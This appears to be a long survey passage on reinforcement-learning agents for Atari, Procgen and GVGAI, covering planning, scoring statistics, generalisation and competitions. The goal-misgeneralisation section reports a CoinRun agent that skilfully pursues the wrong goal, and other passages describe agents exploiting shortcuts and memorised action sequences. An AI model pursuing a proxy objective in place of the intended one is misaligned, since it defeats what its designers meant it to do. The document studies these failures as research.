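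Planning seems to have mattered more during training than during play. The trained agent still played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the network's initial prediction, and its scores levelled off at around 100 simulations. In Ms. Pac-Man, when Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the search-based training with Q-learning in a network of the same size, the agent learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

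MuZero used the same network design, discount factor and search settings for all 57 Atari games, but learned new weights for $h$, $g$ and $f$ in each. For Go, chess and shogi, the team kept the same method but changed the inputs and several settings, including the number of simulations, which rose to 800.

### How DreamerV3 practises inside a learned model

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, aimed to remove this kind of adjustment. They tested DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks, including Atari, Procgen, three-dimensional mazes, simulated robots and Minecraft. In Minecraft, it was the first agent to collect a diamond without human data or a hand-made sequence of easier tasks.

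DreamerV3 also learns a model of each game, but it uses the model for practice and does not search before acting. Training has two parts, which run side by side while the agent plays:

1. The world model learns from recorded play. An encoder compresses each screen into a short code, and a memory combines that code with earlier ones and with the agent's actions. From the memory alone, the model learns to predict the next code. From the memory and the code together, it learns to predict the reward, tell whether the episode continues, and redraw the screen.
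2. The actor and critic learn from imagined play. Starting from a recorded moment, the actor chooses an action, the world model predicts what follows, and the two continue like this for 15 steps. The critic estimates the rewards beyond that point, and both then learn from the result as in other actor-critic methods.

The hard part is making one set of hyperparameters work when a good score is 20 in one game and a million in another. DQN handled this by turning every positive reward into 1, which can change the best way to play. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that an agent trained this way on Bowling learns to avoid strikes, because knocking down pins a few at a time brings more separate rewards.

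DreamerV3 keeps the size of the rewards but measures them on a compressed scale,

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x|+1)$$

which maps 1 to 0.69, 100 to 4.6 and 10,000 to 9.2. Its reward predictor and critic spread probability over a row of bins, evenly spaced on this scale, and their prediction is the weighted average of the bins' original values. The size of each correction to the network depends on the probabilities, so a reward of 10,000 does not cause a correction thousands of times larger than a reward of 1. In Bowling, DreamerV3 averaged 250 points, well above the human reference of 161.

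A similar problem arises with exploration. The actor maximises

$$\frac{R_t - v(s_t)}{\max(1,S)}\,\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \eta\,H[\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)]$$

where $R_t$ is the return estimated from imagined play and $v(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction. $H$ is the entropy of the policy, which is high when the actor spreads its choices widely, and $\eta$ is fixed at 0.0003. Without the division, this small bonus would be negligible in a game with huge scores and could dominate in a game with tiny ones. $S$ is the range of recent returns, measured from the 5th to the 95th percentile to exclude outliers. If an action beats expectations by 500 in a game where $S$ is 10,000, the fraction is 0.05. When $S$ is below 1 the algorithm leaves the difference alone, because in a game with almost no reward, scaling it up would mostly amplify noise.

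After 200 million frames, DreamerV3's median score over the 57 Atari games was 830%, compared with 180% for a version of PPO that Hafner and colleagues had also tuned to work across all the tasks. Training took about eight days per game on one graphics processor. DreamerV3's results outside Atari were less consistent. On Deep Sea, a small task designed to test exploration, it scored 0 out of 1, while an older method built for exploration scored 1.

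DreamerV3's "single configuration" kept the learning rate, loss weights and discount factor the same throughout, but the amount of training per step of play varied between groups of tasks by a factor of up to 32, and two groups of robot tasks used a much smaller network. Hafner and colleagues chose the amount of training and the network size to fit the data and computing available, and found that larger networks and more training reliably helped. Earlier methods needed much more adjustment, but DreamerV3 still learns a separate world model and policy for each task, as Luo and colleagues note.

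MuZero and DreamerV3 differ in what their models learn. MuZero's model isn't trained to redraw the screen, on the grounds that this would waste capacity when most of the picture may not matter. But when Hafner and colleagues stopped DreamerV3's internal representations from learning through reconstruction, performance fell far more than when they stopped them from learning through rewards and values. Screens provide something to learn from at every step, even when rewards are rare. Both approaches work, so the evidence doesn't favour one kind of model for every game.

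### Learning from two hours of play

An algorithm that needs ten years of play to learn a game is general in a rather expensive way. The Atari 100k test allows an agent only 100,000 actions, or 400,000 frames, in each of 26 games. That is just under two hours of play, about as much practice as the human expert in the 2013 DQN tests had, and 1/500 of the usual 200 million frames. Hafner and colleagues collected these results, in percent of the human reference:

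| Agent | Approach | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | model-free | 11 | 2 |
| SimPLe | learned model | 33 | 13 |
| SPR | model-free, with an added prediction task | 62 | 40 |
| TWM | learned model | 96 | 51 |
| IRIS | learned model | 105 | 29 |
| DreamerV3 | learned model | 125 | 49 |
| EfficientZero | learned model and search | 190 | 109 |

EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero published in 2021, was the first agent to pass the human reference on both averages. Its test was slightly different from the others' because its makers used higher-resolution images, told the agent when it lost a life, and restarted games early to give it more varied experience. IRIS used a separate exploration setting for Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, and scored 31, while DreamerV3 scored 0 without one.

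In 2023, BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") reached this level without a model or search. It used a much larger network than earlier model-free agents, trained it several times on each piece of experience, and periodically reset part of its weights to keep it from overfitting to early data. Its mean score was about 225% and its median about 92%. In 2024, EfficientZero V2 reached a mean of about 243% and a median of about 129%. TWISTER, a 2025 agent that trains its policy inside a learned model as DreamerV3 does, had a mean of 162%, lower than both.

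Such results weaken the objection that deep reinforcement learning always needs years of play to match a person. But a high average can hide very uneven scores across games. DreamerV3's average of 125% includes 82 points in Boxing, where the human scored 12, and the zero in Freeway.

### Why averages can disagree

In the table above, IRIS has a higher mean score than TWM but a lower median. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends a third summary, the interquartile mean. To compute it, researchers pool the scores from every game and training run, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest.

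Suppose two agents each train once on eight games and get these human-normalised scores, sorted from worst to best:

| | Scores | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 10.0 | 1.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Agent B | 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

A wins easily on the mean, but more than two thirds of its total comes from one game. B wins on the median, which depends only on the two middle scores and would be the same if B's three zeros were 0.7s. A wins on the interquartile mean, which leaves out its score of 10. The interquartile mean is $(0.6+0.7+0.7+0.8)/4 = 0.70$ for A and $(0+0.8+0.8+0.9)/4 = 0.625$ for B.

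The interquartile mean discards the worst quarter of the scores, so it could exclude all six of MuZero's failures among 57 games. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest reporting the optimality gap, the average shortfall below a target such as the human score, with no credit for exceeding it. In the example, the gap is 0.33 for A and 0.44 for B, so A is closer to the target. The optimality gap is more informative than the interquartile mean for judging whether an algorithm can learn every game in a collection.

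Luck can also change a ranking, since two training runs of the same algorithm may end with quite different scores. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on all 26 games of Atari 100k, whereas most published results came from three or five runs. They found that estimating the median reliably would take roughly 50 to 100 runs, which few researchers have the computing power to do. The interquartile mean needs far fewer. They also found that an algorithm called CURL had beaten an older one, DER, in published scores only because the scoring had changed. The CURL paper reported the best result reached during training instead of the result at the end, and when Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did much better than CURL.

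### Memorised action sequences

Without added randomness in an Atari game, an agent can also get a high score by memorizing a sequence of actions instead of learning to play. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with a program called the Brute, which records every sequence of actions it has tried and the resulting score. It replays the best sequence so far, occasionally tries a random change, and keeps the change if the score improves. It needs to try each sequence only once because the same actions always produce the same result.

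After 50 million frames, the Brute averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, compared with DQN's 3,501, and 1,432 in Space Invaders, compared with DQN's 673. It scored lower than DQN in the other three games tested. In an earlier comparison under different rules, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

Sticky actions, the 25% chance on each frame that the emulator repeats the previous action, break this strategy. If a memorised sequence switches buttons 20 times, the chance that every switch takes effect on the intended frame is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. After a late switch, the ball or the enemy is no longer where the sequence requires, and an agent that ignores the screen can't correct for this. With sticky actions, the Brute's average score fell to 308 in Asterix and to 148 in Space Invaders, the same as random play. DQN's average changed little, to 3,123 in Asterix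 and 687 in Space Invaders.

Earlier safeguards were weaker. A common one was to do nothing for a random number of frames, up to 30, at the start of each episode. This has no effect in Freeway, and in other games the rest of the episode remains completely predictable. MuZero's 2019 results used these random starts, while DreamerV3's used sticky actions. This difference makes the two sets of scores less comparable, though it doesn't mean MuZero memorised its games.

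Rules like these can matter almost as much as the algorithm. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with sticky actions, all 18 actions available and no signal for losing a life. Its median score, measured against human world records, fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. That drop was nearly as large as the gap between DQN and Rainbow under the same rules.

### Which human?

Those percentages are tiny because they compare agents with world records. On the usual scale, where 100% is the games tester's score, Rainbow's median was over 200%, while the median world record is about 4,400%. Toromanoff and colleagues argue that the tester was closer to a beginner than to an expert, and that beating such a player does not justify the word "superhuman". They collected world records for 58 games and used them instead of the tester's scores. Their improved version of Rainbow had a median of 3.1% of the record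 and beat the record in only four games. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) makes the same case and proposes further measures based on the records.

Later agents narrowed the gap, but unevenly. MuZero scored 243,401 points in Ms. Pac-Man, where the usual human baseline is 6,952 and the record is 290,090. After subtracting the score of random play from each number, MuZero reached 3,659% of the baseline and 84% of the record. It scored almost three times the record in Alien, but zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the record is over 1.2 million. DreamerV3 averages 38% of the records after 200 million frames, with each game capped at 100%.

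Human records also have problems as a benchmark. They come from the most dedicated players, often after years of practice. Some took many hours of continuous play, so an agent can't match them under the 30-minute episode limit most researchers use, however well it plays. In easy games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, the score depends mainly on the time allowed. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore removed the limit and stopped an episode only if the agent had gone five minutes without any reward.

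Matching the human tester's score is reasonable evidence that an algorithm can learn to play a game competently, but a claim of mastery is better judged against the human record score. Algorithms from 2020 met the tester's standard on every game in the Atari collection. Neither comparison accounts for the amount of practice unless the experiment limits it, as Atari 100k does.

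## New levels and altered versions of a familiar game

The Atari scores so far come from agents playing the same game they trained on. An agent can earn such a score by learning to play, or by picking up habits that work only on screens it has already seen. To tell which has happened, researchers test it on a new level or change a detail of the rules or graphics.

### Mastering the levels without learning the game

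In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), who made the Procgen games, trained agents on computer-generated levels that always came in the same order. An agent moved on when it completed a level, and the episode ended when it failed, roughly as in an Atari game. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers put the levels in random order, scores collapsed, and they concluded that the agents had learned "almost nothing" about the levels in general.

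Reward alone can't prevent an agent from learning rules that fail on new levels. Suppose a training level has a purple background and a gap near the start. The rule "jump when the background is purple" earns the same reward there as "jump at the gap", so training doesn't favor the second. Researchers call the purple rule a shortcut because it works in training only through a coincidence that may not hold elsewhere. The training score doesn't show whether an agent relies on a shortcut.

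Sticky actions, which stop an agent from replaying a memorised sequence of buttons, don't reliably prevent it from memorising levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) cites experiments in which agents memorised particular mazes despite sticky actions. A more dependable way to detect memorisation is to keep some levels out of training and measure the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test scores.

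### How many levels are enough?

CoinRun, the first of the Procgen games, is a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right beyond obstacles and monsters. In the 2018 study, the researchers used PPO to train agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, plus one agent that got a new level every time. Each agent had 256 million steps of practice. They repeated all this with two networks, the small one from the 2015 DQN and a deeper one from IMPALA, an actor-critic system that collects experience from many copies of a game in parallel. The table gives the percentage of levels solved:

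| Training levels | DQN network, training | DQN network, new levels | IMPALA network, training | IMPALA network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 levels, both networks had a gap of about 33 points, so the better network did not narrow it. With 4,000 levels, the better network reduced the gap from 12 points to 2.

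Other games need more training levels. In a maze game where the agent saw only the nine-by-nine cells around it, the gap between training and test performance was still 24 points with 1,000 mazes and disappeared only at about 128,000. Agents overfitted badly to small training sets in almost all of the 16 Procgen games, and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

In many of these games, training scores also rose once the training set passed a certain size, even though a larger set is harder to memorise. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mix of easy and hard levels, since an agent trained on more levels is more likely to learn skills on easy ones that carry over to hard ones.

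### What narrowed the gap

The 2018 study also tried several standard remedies for overfitting, using 500 CoinRun levels:

- L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, clearly reduced the gap.
- Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, helped less.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, gave a significant boost.
- Data augmentation also raised test scores. The version here covered random rectangles of the screen with random colours.

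Cobbe and colleagues found that combining data augmentation, batch normalisation and L2 regularisation worked only slightly better than using one of them alone, which suggested to them that all three address much the same problem. Making the agent act more randomly during training helped more than any of the three, but these runs were twice as long as most of the others.

Training on more levels and using a better network both greatly improved performance on new levels. With 500 training levels, switching to the better network raised the success rate on new levels by about 10 percentage points. Increasing the number of training levels from 500 to 4,000 with that network added another 16. In Procgen, the researchers made the IMPALA network two and then four times as wide, and both learning speed and test scores improved significantly. The widest version had about sixteen times as many weights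 as the original. The small DQN network hardly learned the Procgen games.

### Checking the gap against random play

The gap between an agent's scores on training levels and new levels is easier to interpret next to the score of an agent that presses buttons at random. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) makes this comparison for eight Procgen games, using agents trained on 200 levels for a short run of 8 million steps. In Heist, a game of keys and locked doors, the trained agents scored 2.88 on new levels and random play scored 3.15. Training for 25 million steps raised the score on the training levels to 6.94 but did not improve the score on new ones, so the gap widened only because the agents got better at familiar levels.

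Keshari also found that an agent's score can depend on how the tester selects actions from its policy. The tester can draw each action from the probabilities that PPO's network outputs, or always take the most probable one. In Miner, the same trained agents scored 5.93 on new levels with the first method and 0.60 with the second, while random play scored 1.17. The second method may have done worse because it can make an agent repeat the same mistake until time runs out. In FruitBot, however, the second method did better. The two methods select nearly the same actions when the network gives one action a very high probability, so the choice should matter most for agents whose probabilities are still spread across several actions after a short training run.

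### Changing the game through its memory

New Procgen levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so they vary only in the ways the training levels do. HackAtari, software by Delfosse and colleagues, changes things that never varied in training. The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so HackAtari overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. It has more than 224 variations, such as recoloured objects, frozen enemies and moved shields. Most should be no harder for a person than the original game, because otherwise an agent's lower score might only reflect the added difficulty.

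In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above. The paddle's height is therefore a good guide to the ball's height, and an agent can return shots by following the paddle. The altered version removes this guide by holding the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent. The ball behaves as before and the opponent is easier to beat, but DQN's score fell from 19 to −15 and PPO's from 18 to −15, on a scale from −21 to 21. IMPALA's fell from 9 to 6.

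In Freeway, the agent steers a chicken across a busy road and earns a point per crossing. When one variation stopped all the cars, DQN went from 27 crossings to none and PPO from 31 to about 8, while IMPALA improved slightly, from 33 to 35. Perhaps the agents had learned to time their steps by the traffic. But stationary cars alone don't explain the failures, because in another variation with stopped cars, labelled "edge", PPO scored 39 and IMPALA only 11.

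The main comparison covers 17 games and 32 variations. The agents trained on the original games, with sticky actions and in most cases for 200 million frames, and got no practice on the variations. The table shows how far each agent's average fell, measured by the interquartile mean of its human-normalised scores:

| Agent | Input | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| M-DQN (a refinement of DQN) | screen | 1.4 |
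| C51 (a refinement of DQN, 12 games only) | screen | 1.4 |
| DQN | screen | 1.3 |
| PPO | screen | 1.2 |
| i-DQN (a refinement of DQN) | screen | 1.0 |
| IMPALA | screen | 0.5 |
| PPO with object masks | outlines of objects | 0.7 |
| PPO with object planes | a separate layer for each type of object | 0.6 |
| PPO with object lists | types and positions of objects | 0.6 |
| SCoBots (decision trees) | objects and their relations | 0.2 |

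IMPALA was the only screen-based agent whose average on the variations stayed above the human tester's. But its score fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also gave to people, and in Kangaroo it fell from 6,244 points to zero.

The agents in the last four rows receive objects that another program has picked out of the picture, which protects them from changes of colour. Painting the paddle and ball red in Breakout cut ordinary PPO's score from 391 to 4, but the version with object masks only fell from 259 to 256. The agents coped less well with changes to the rules. With the lazy paddle in Pong, the object-list agent fell from 19 to −20, while SCoBots stayed at about 16.

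The small drops in these rows partly reflect lower scores in the original games. SCoBots scored zero in the original Kangaroo, so its score could not fall. The mask and plane agents had trained for only 40 million frames, which makes them harder to compare with the rest.

### How people coped with the same changes

To check that the variations were easy, Delfosse and colleagues tested 128 people recruited online. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and one variation for 15 minutes each. Average scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, from 997 to 674, where the variation has a different maze. In Kangaroo, removing the monkeys and falling coconuts raised the human average from 460 to 2,431. The six screen-based agents had scored between 6,244 and 14,269 in the original,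 but none scored above 81 in this variation.

This is good evidence that people adapt better, but it doesn't show much about who plays better. The human average in Pong was −15 in the original game and −12 with the lazy paddle, so these players did only slightly better than the agents whose performance had supposedly collapsed. Everyone played the variation last, so some of the improvement may come from practice. People could also learn during their 15 minutes with the new version, while the agents' weights stayed fixed. A fairer comparison would let the agents train for 15 minutes too, though few of these algorithms learn much in that time.

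Some drops also probably don't show a shortcut of the kind found in Pong. In Kangaroo, the agents punched monkeys for points rather than rescuing the baby kangaroo. Without the monkeys, they lose their main source of points. They had learned a strategy that scored well but was incomplete, which is a different fault from relying on the wrong paddle in Pong.

*JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds Atari games from scratch in open code, so researchers can make more precise changes by editing the rules directly instead of searching for the right byte of memory.

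### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong goal

With the lazy paddle, DQN could no longer return the ball. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) looked for cases in which an agent keeps its skill. They define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent still acts competently in a changed environment but appears to pursue something other than the reward it trained on.

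The main experiment in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" used CoinRun. The researchers trained a PPO agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still jumped over the obstacles and avoided the monsters, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, going right and getting the coin had always produced the same reward.

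The success rate alone can hide this. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and reports that the agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5% just by bumping into it along the way.

Moving right was only one of several goals the agent might have learned. It might instead have been heading for the wall behind the coin, so Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable. The agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it got that far, which suggests that its policy had learned to move right. But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, had learned to value the wall. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them.

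To separate this failure from a lost skill more formally, the researchers compare two explanations of a path $\tau$. One is that the path comes from an agent heading for some goal, and the other is that it comes from a device with fixed reactions to what is in front of it. They speak of goal misgeneralisation when the reward is low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

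Langosco and colleagues tried this in a small grid world, on paths that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be. The negative log-probability, where lower means a better fit, was 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the device explanation. For paths that mostly wandered at random, the figures were 72 and 69, so the device explanation fitted slightly better. The researchers admit that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger games. In those games, "goal" is shorthand for what the agent's behaviour reliably achieves, and using the word doesn't require assuming that the network represents a goal.

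Training levels sometimes leave the right goal unclear. Researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, but its training hadn't established whether colour or shape mattered.

### Where do the shortcuts come from?

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The cause could be the learning algorithm, the narrow range of situations the agents train on, or their lack of the background knowledge that people bring to a game.

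The algorithm seems the least likely cause of the poor results. DQN and PPO learn in quite different ways, and both did very badly on HackAtari. IMPALA did better, but it had a more complex network than most of the others, so the comparison doesn't show whether its algorithm or its network helped. Unlike MuZero and DreamerV3, none of the agents learned a model of the game, so an algorithm less similar to those tested might behave differently.

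The evidence against narrow training is much stronger, because Langosco and colleagues changed the training levels and kept the algorithm the same. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the original failure and adds that training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The agent needed variation in the feature that would later change, rather than more levels, since training on 100,000 levels with the coin in one place had failed.

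Background knowledge also matters. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents on 13 Atari games with the same algorithm, network and amount of practice. One received each object's position on the screen, and the other received its position relative to the player. With relative positions, a cauldron just to the player's right in Asterix looks the same to the agent wherever the two are on the screen, so the agent has to learn what to do only once. Using relative positions raised the average human-normalised score from 0.54 to 1.10. On HackAtari variations of the games, the agent with relative positions lost 4% of its score, compared with 30% for the other.

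The researchers supplied this knowledge by choosing the player as the reference point and having a program read the objects' positions from the game's memory. An agent that sees only pixels would have to discover this for itself.

Narrow training seems to make shortcuts possible, and the design of the network and its input helps determine which one the agent learns. The evidence applies to agents that train on one unchanging game from raw pixels, and it doesn't show that reinforcement learning must produce shortcuts. The coin experiments show that adding a little of the right variety to training can remove a shortcut.

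### Generated levels, ordered by difficulty

A level generator can supply variety, but an agent that practises on random levels wastes time on those it has already mastered and those it can't yet solve. Unsupervised environment design is a family of methods for choosing more useful levels. According to *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), these methods describe levels by adjustable settings, such as grid size, and change those settings during training to suit the agent's abilities. Researchers often describe this as a game between a student (the agent) and a teacher (the program that picks the levels).

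The teacher needs a way to measure which levels are useful. One option is regret, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own. An impossible level has no regret, because even a perfect player would fail it. The best possible return is usually unknown, so practical methods estimate regret indirectly. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead favours levels that the agent solves some of the time. A simple score of this kind is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. The score is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves nine times in ten, and zero for one it always or never solves.

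Prioritised level replay is a widely used method that works with levels the agent has already met. It gives each level a score for how much the agent might still learn there, usually based on how far the critic's predictions were off. It then picks the next level $l$ with probability

$$P(l) = (1-\rho)\,P_S(l) + \rho\,P_C(l)$$

$P_S$ favours levels with high scores, $P_C$ favours levels the agent hasn't played for a while, and $\rho$ sets the balance. For example, a level with a low, old score might have $P_S = 0.1$ and $P_C = 0.7$. If $\rho = 0.1$, its probability is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.16$. With $P_S$ alone it would be 0.1, and if the agent had forgotten how to play the level, this would take longer to detect.

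In *Imagined Autocurricula*, Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025) applied this method to levels that exist only inside a learned model. They trained the model on recordings of seven Procgen games, then trained agents entirely on its predictions. Half the time, an agent started from a random recorded moment and played for a random number of steps. The other half, it returned to a starting point where the outcome had been better than the critic predicted. These agents did significantly better on new levels than earlier methods that learn from recordings.

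*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) explains a drawback of choosing levels this way. The teacher's choices depend on the student's progress, so the mix of levels shifts while the policy changes, and the critic has to adjust to both. Many methods also assume an endless supply of levels and practice. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026) aim for a teacher that needs fewer levels and less practice. The teacher builds a description of the student from how the student plays a set of evaluation levels, then generates new levels to match that description.

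A teacher algorithm can choose only from the levels its generator can make. In the 100,000 levels on which Langosco and colleagues trained their agent, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so no ordering of those levels could have taught the agent to look for it elsewhere.

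## Competitions on games the agent has not seen before

New levels leave most of a game unchanged. Testing an agent on an entirely new game is harder to organise, because the game also has to be new to the agent's programmers. Contests devoted to one known game, such as those for Doom, Minecraft and NetHack, can't test how an agent handles an unfamiliar game. In *General Video Game AI*, Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018) give the example of a car-racing contest that ran for more than five years. The entries got faster but relied more and more on engineering for that one game.

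The General Video Game AI (GVGAI) competition began in 2014 and tests agents on arcade games that nobody outside the organising team has seen. The organisers need new games for every round, because a game is no longer unknown once it has been used. They write these games in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which makes them quick to produce.

### A small game in VGDL

Tom Schaul, who had earlier proposed measuring intelligence on games drawn at random from such a language, released the first VGDL game engine in 2013. GVGAI's organisers designed their games by hand instead. A VGDL game consists of objects on a grid, rules for what happens when two objects collide, and conditions for winning and losing. In slightly simplified notation, a game about a key and a door could look like this:

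```
SpriteSet
    wall, door, key  > Immovable
    ghost            > RandomNPC
    avatar           > MovingAvatar
        nokey
        withkey
InteractionSet
    avatar wall      > stepBack
    ghost wall       > stepBack
    nokey door       > stepBack
    nokey key        > transformTo withkey, remove key, score +1
    door withkey     > killSprite, score +1
    avatar ghost     > killSprite, score -1
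TerminationSet
    no door left     > win
    no avatar left   > lose
LevelMapping
    w > wall   D > door   K > key   G > ghost   A > nokey
```

A separate file draws the level, with one character for each square:

```
wwwwwwwww
wA..w..Dw
w...w...w
w.K...G.w
wwwwwwwww
```

The avatar is the figure the player controls. It starts without a key, and the door pushes it back. Touching the key earns a point and turns the avatar into a version that can open the door. Opening the door earns another point and wins the game. The ghost wanders at random. Each collision rule affects the object named first, so "avatar ghost > killSprite" means the ghost kills the avatar. If the designer reverses the two names and changes the score to +1, the avatar kills the ghost and earns a point, which changes the best way to play even though the screen looks the same.

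The agent never sees this description. It receives the score, the available actions, a history of collisions and the position of every object. It is also given an arbitrary number for each type of object and the type's broad category, such as moving character or collectable item. It has to find out for itself whether to chase or avoid objects of type 7, for example.

### The planning track and its winners

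*The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition*, by Perez, Samothrakis and colleagues, describes the first contest. The organisers made 30 games with five levels each and divided them into three sets of ten. They published one set and let entrants try their agents on a second through the contest server, which showed the results but not the games. The third set decided the ranking, and no entrant could run an agent on it beforehand.

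Agents in this planning track could query a forward model, the game's own simulator. They had one second to prepare and 40 milliseconds for each move. If an agent took between 40 and 50 milliseconds, the game continued as if the agent had done nothing. If it took longer, the agent was disqualified from that playthrough.

The winner was OLETS, a tree search by Adrien Couëtoux. The table shows the percentage of plays that four of the agents won:

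| Agent | Published games | Trial games | Final games |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS (winner) | 80 | 48 | 51 |
| JinJerry (second) | 66 | 28 | 43 |
| Sample MCTS (third) | 54 | 22 | 32 |
| Random play | 10 | 8 | 16 |

OLETS and JinJerry did much better on the games their authors could study than on the unseen ones. Sample MCTS, a plain tree search that the organisers supplied as a starting point, also did worse on the unseen games, so tuning to the published games probably doesn't fully explain the drop.

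Unlike OLETS, Sample MCTS stores the game state it reaches when it first tries a sequence of actions and reuses that state in later simulations. Many VGDL games involve chance, so the stored state might be unusual. Suppose a ghost has an even chance of stepping into the avatar's path when the avatar moves right. If the ghost happens to step away in the first simulation, Sample MCTS keeps treating the move as safe. OLETS stores only statistics about the actions and runs the simulator again each time, so the ghost kills the avatar in about half the simulations of that move, and the estimated value of moving right falls.

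The ranking favored agents that did well across many games. In each game, the top ten agents received points for their placement, from 25 for first to 1 for tenth, however close or far apart their results were. The agent IdealStandard mainly looked for paths to doors and items. It won 134 of its 500 final plays, more than the fourth-place agent, but finished thirteenth because its wins came from too few games. In the trial game Camel Race, where the player only has to reach a goal before the other runners, IdealStandard came first and OLETS got no points.

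YOLOBOT won four of the eight single-player planning contests held up to 2018. It begins with a search suited to games without chance and switches to a tree search if the game turns out to involve chance. This resembles an agent that combines several networks and picks one for each game, except that YOLOBOT's parts are general search methods that need no training on the game. Another winner, YBCriber, discards any simulated state that contains no new fact, such as an object in a place where the search has not yet seen it. This keeps it from wasting time on different routes to nearly the same situation.

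Even so, Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that the best agents rarely won more than about half of their plays on a contest's games. One researcher gave Sample MCTS's method up to 30 times the computing time, and it improved only marginally, mostly by losing less often before time ran out. The winners depended on an accurate simulator. When researchers made it unreliable or sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with another, the simple sample agents rose to the top of the rankings.

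### Why learning agents did worse

GVGAI's learning track removed the simulator. In 2017, each agent had five minutes to practise on three levels of a game before playing two other levels. The winner used a simple form of Q-learning. YOLOBOT, which replaced the simulator with its own model of collisions, did poorly.

In 2018, the organisers named the three games in advance, published two levels of each, and let entrants train for as long as they liked, so the competition now tested agents on new levels rather than new games. Only one group entered, with two agents, and the winner's scores were close to those of random play. The organisers also ran DQN on two of the games. In one, it scored nothing on any of the hidden levels. In the other, it averaged 61.5 points on the first hidden level, which was very similar to a training level, and −1 on the next. OLETS, which used a simulator, scored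 41.7 and 48.6 on those two levels.

Rodriguez Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI*, compared planners and learners on eight games. The planners had a simulator and no training. The learners, two versions of DQN and an actor-critic method called A2C, had no simulator but trained for a million frames on the level they were scored on. The table gives the best average score of each kind:

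| Game | Random play | Best planner | Best learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | 52 | 80.4 | 77 |
| Wait For Breakfast | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Frogs | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Missile Command | −2.2 | 6.8 | 8 |
| Seaquest | 17.2 | 638 | 1,200 |
| Boulder Dash | 1.4 | 16.4 | 15.5 |
| Zelda | −5.2 | 7.6 | 6 |
| Superman | 4 | 6,699 | 800 |

In Frogs, the player scores only by reaching the exit. A planner can find the exit in simulation and then walk there, and two of the three planners always did. A learner has to reach the exit by chance before it has any reward to learn from, and none did within a million frames. Superman has a milder form of the same problem, since catching a villain earns no points until the player delivers him to jail. Seaquest gives points along the way, and A2C scored almost twice as much there as the best planner.

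The planners could make their fatal mistakes in simulation, and they were ready for any game, whereas a learner needed hours of training for each one. Their lead therefore doesn't show that search is a better route to general play than learning. Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe an experiment that supports this reading. Two researchers built an agent that learned an approximate simulator under the 2017 rules. It beat the contest's best entry but remained far behind the best planners, which had the real simulator.

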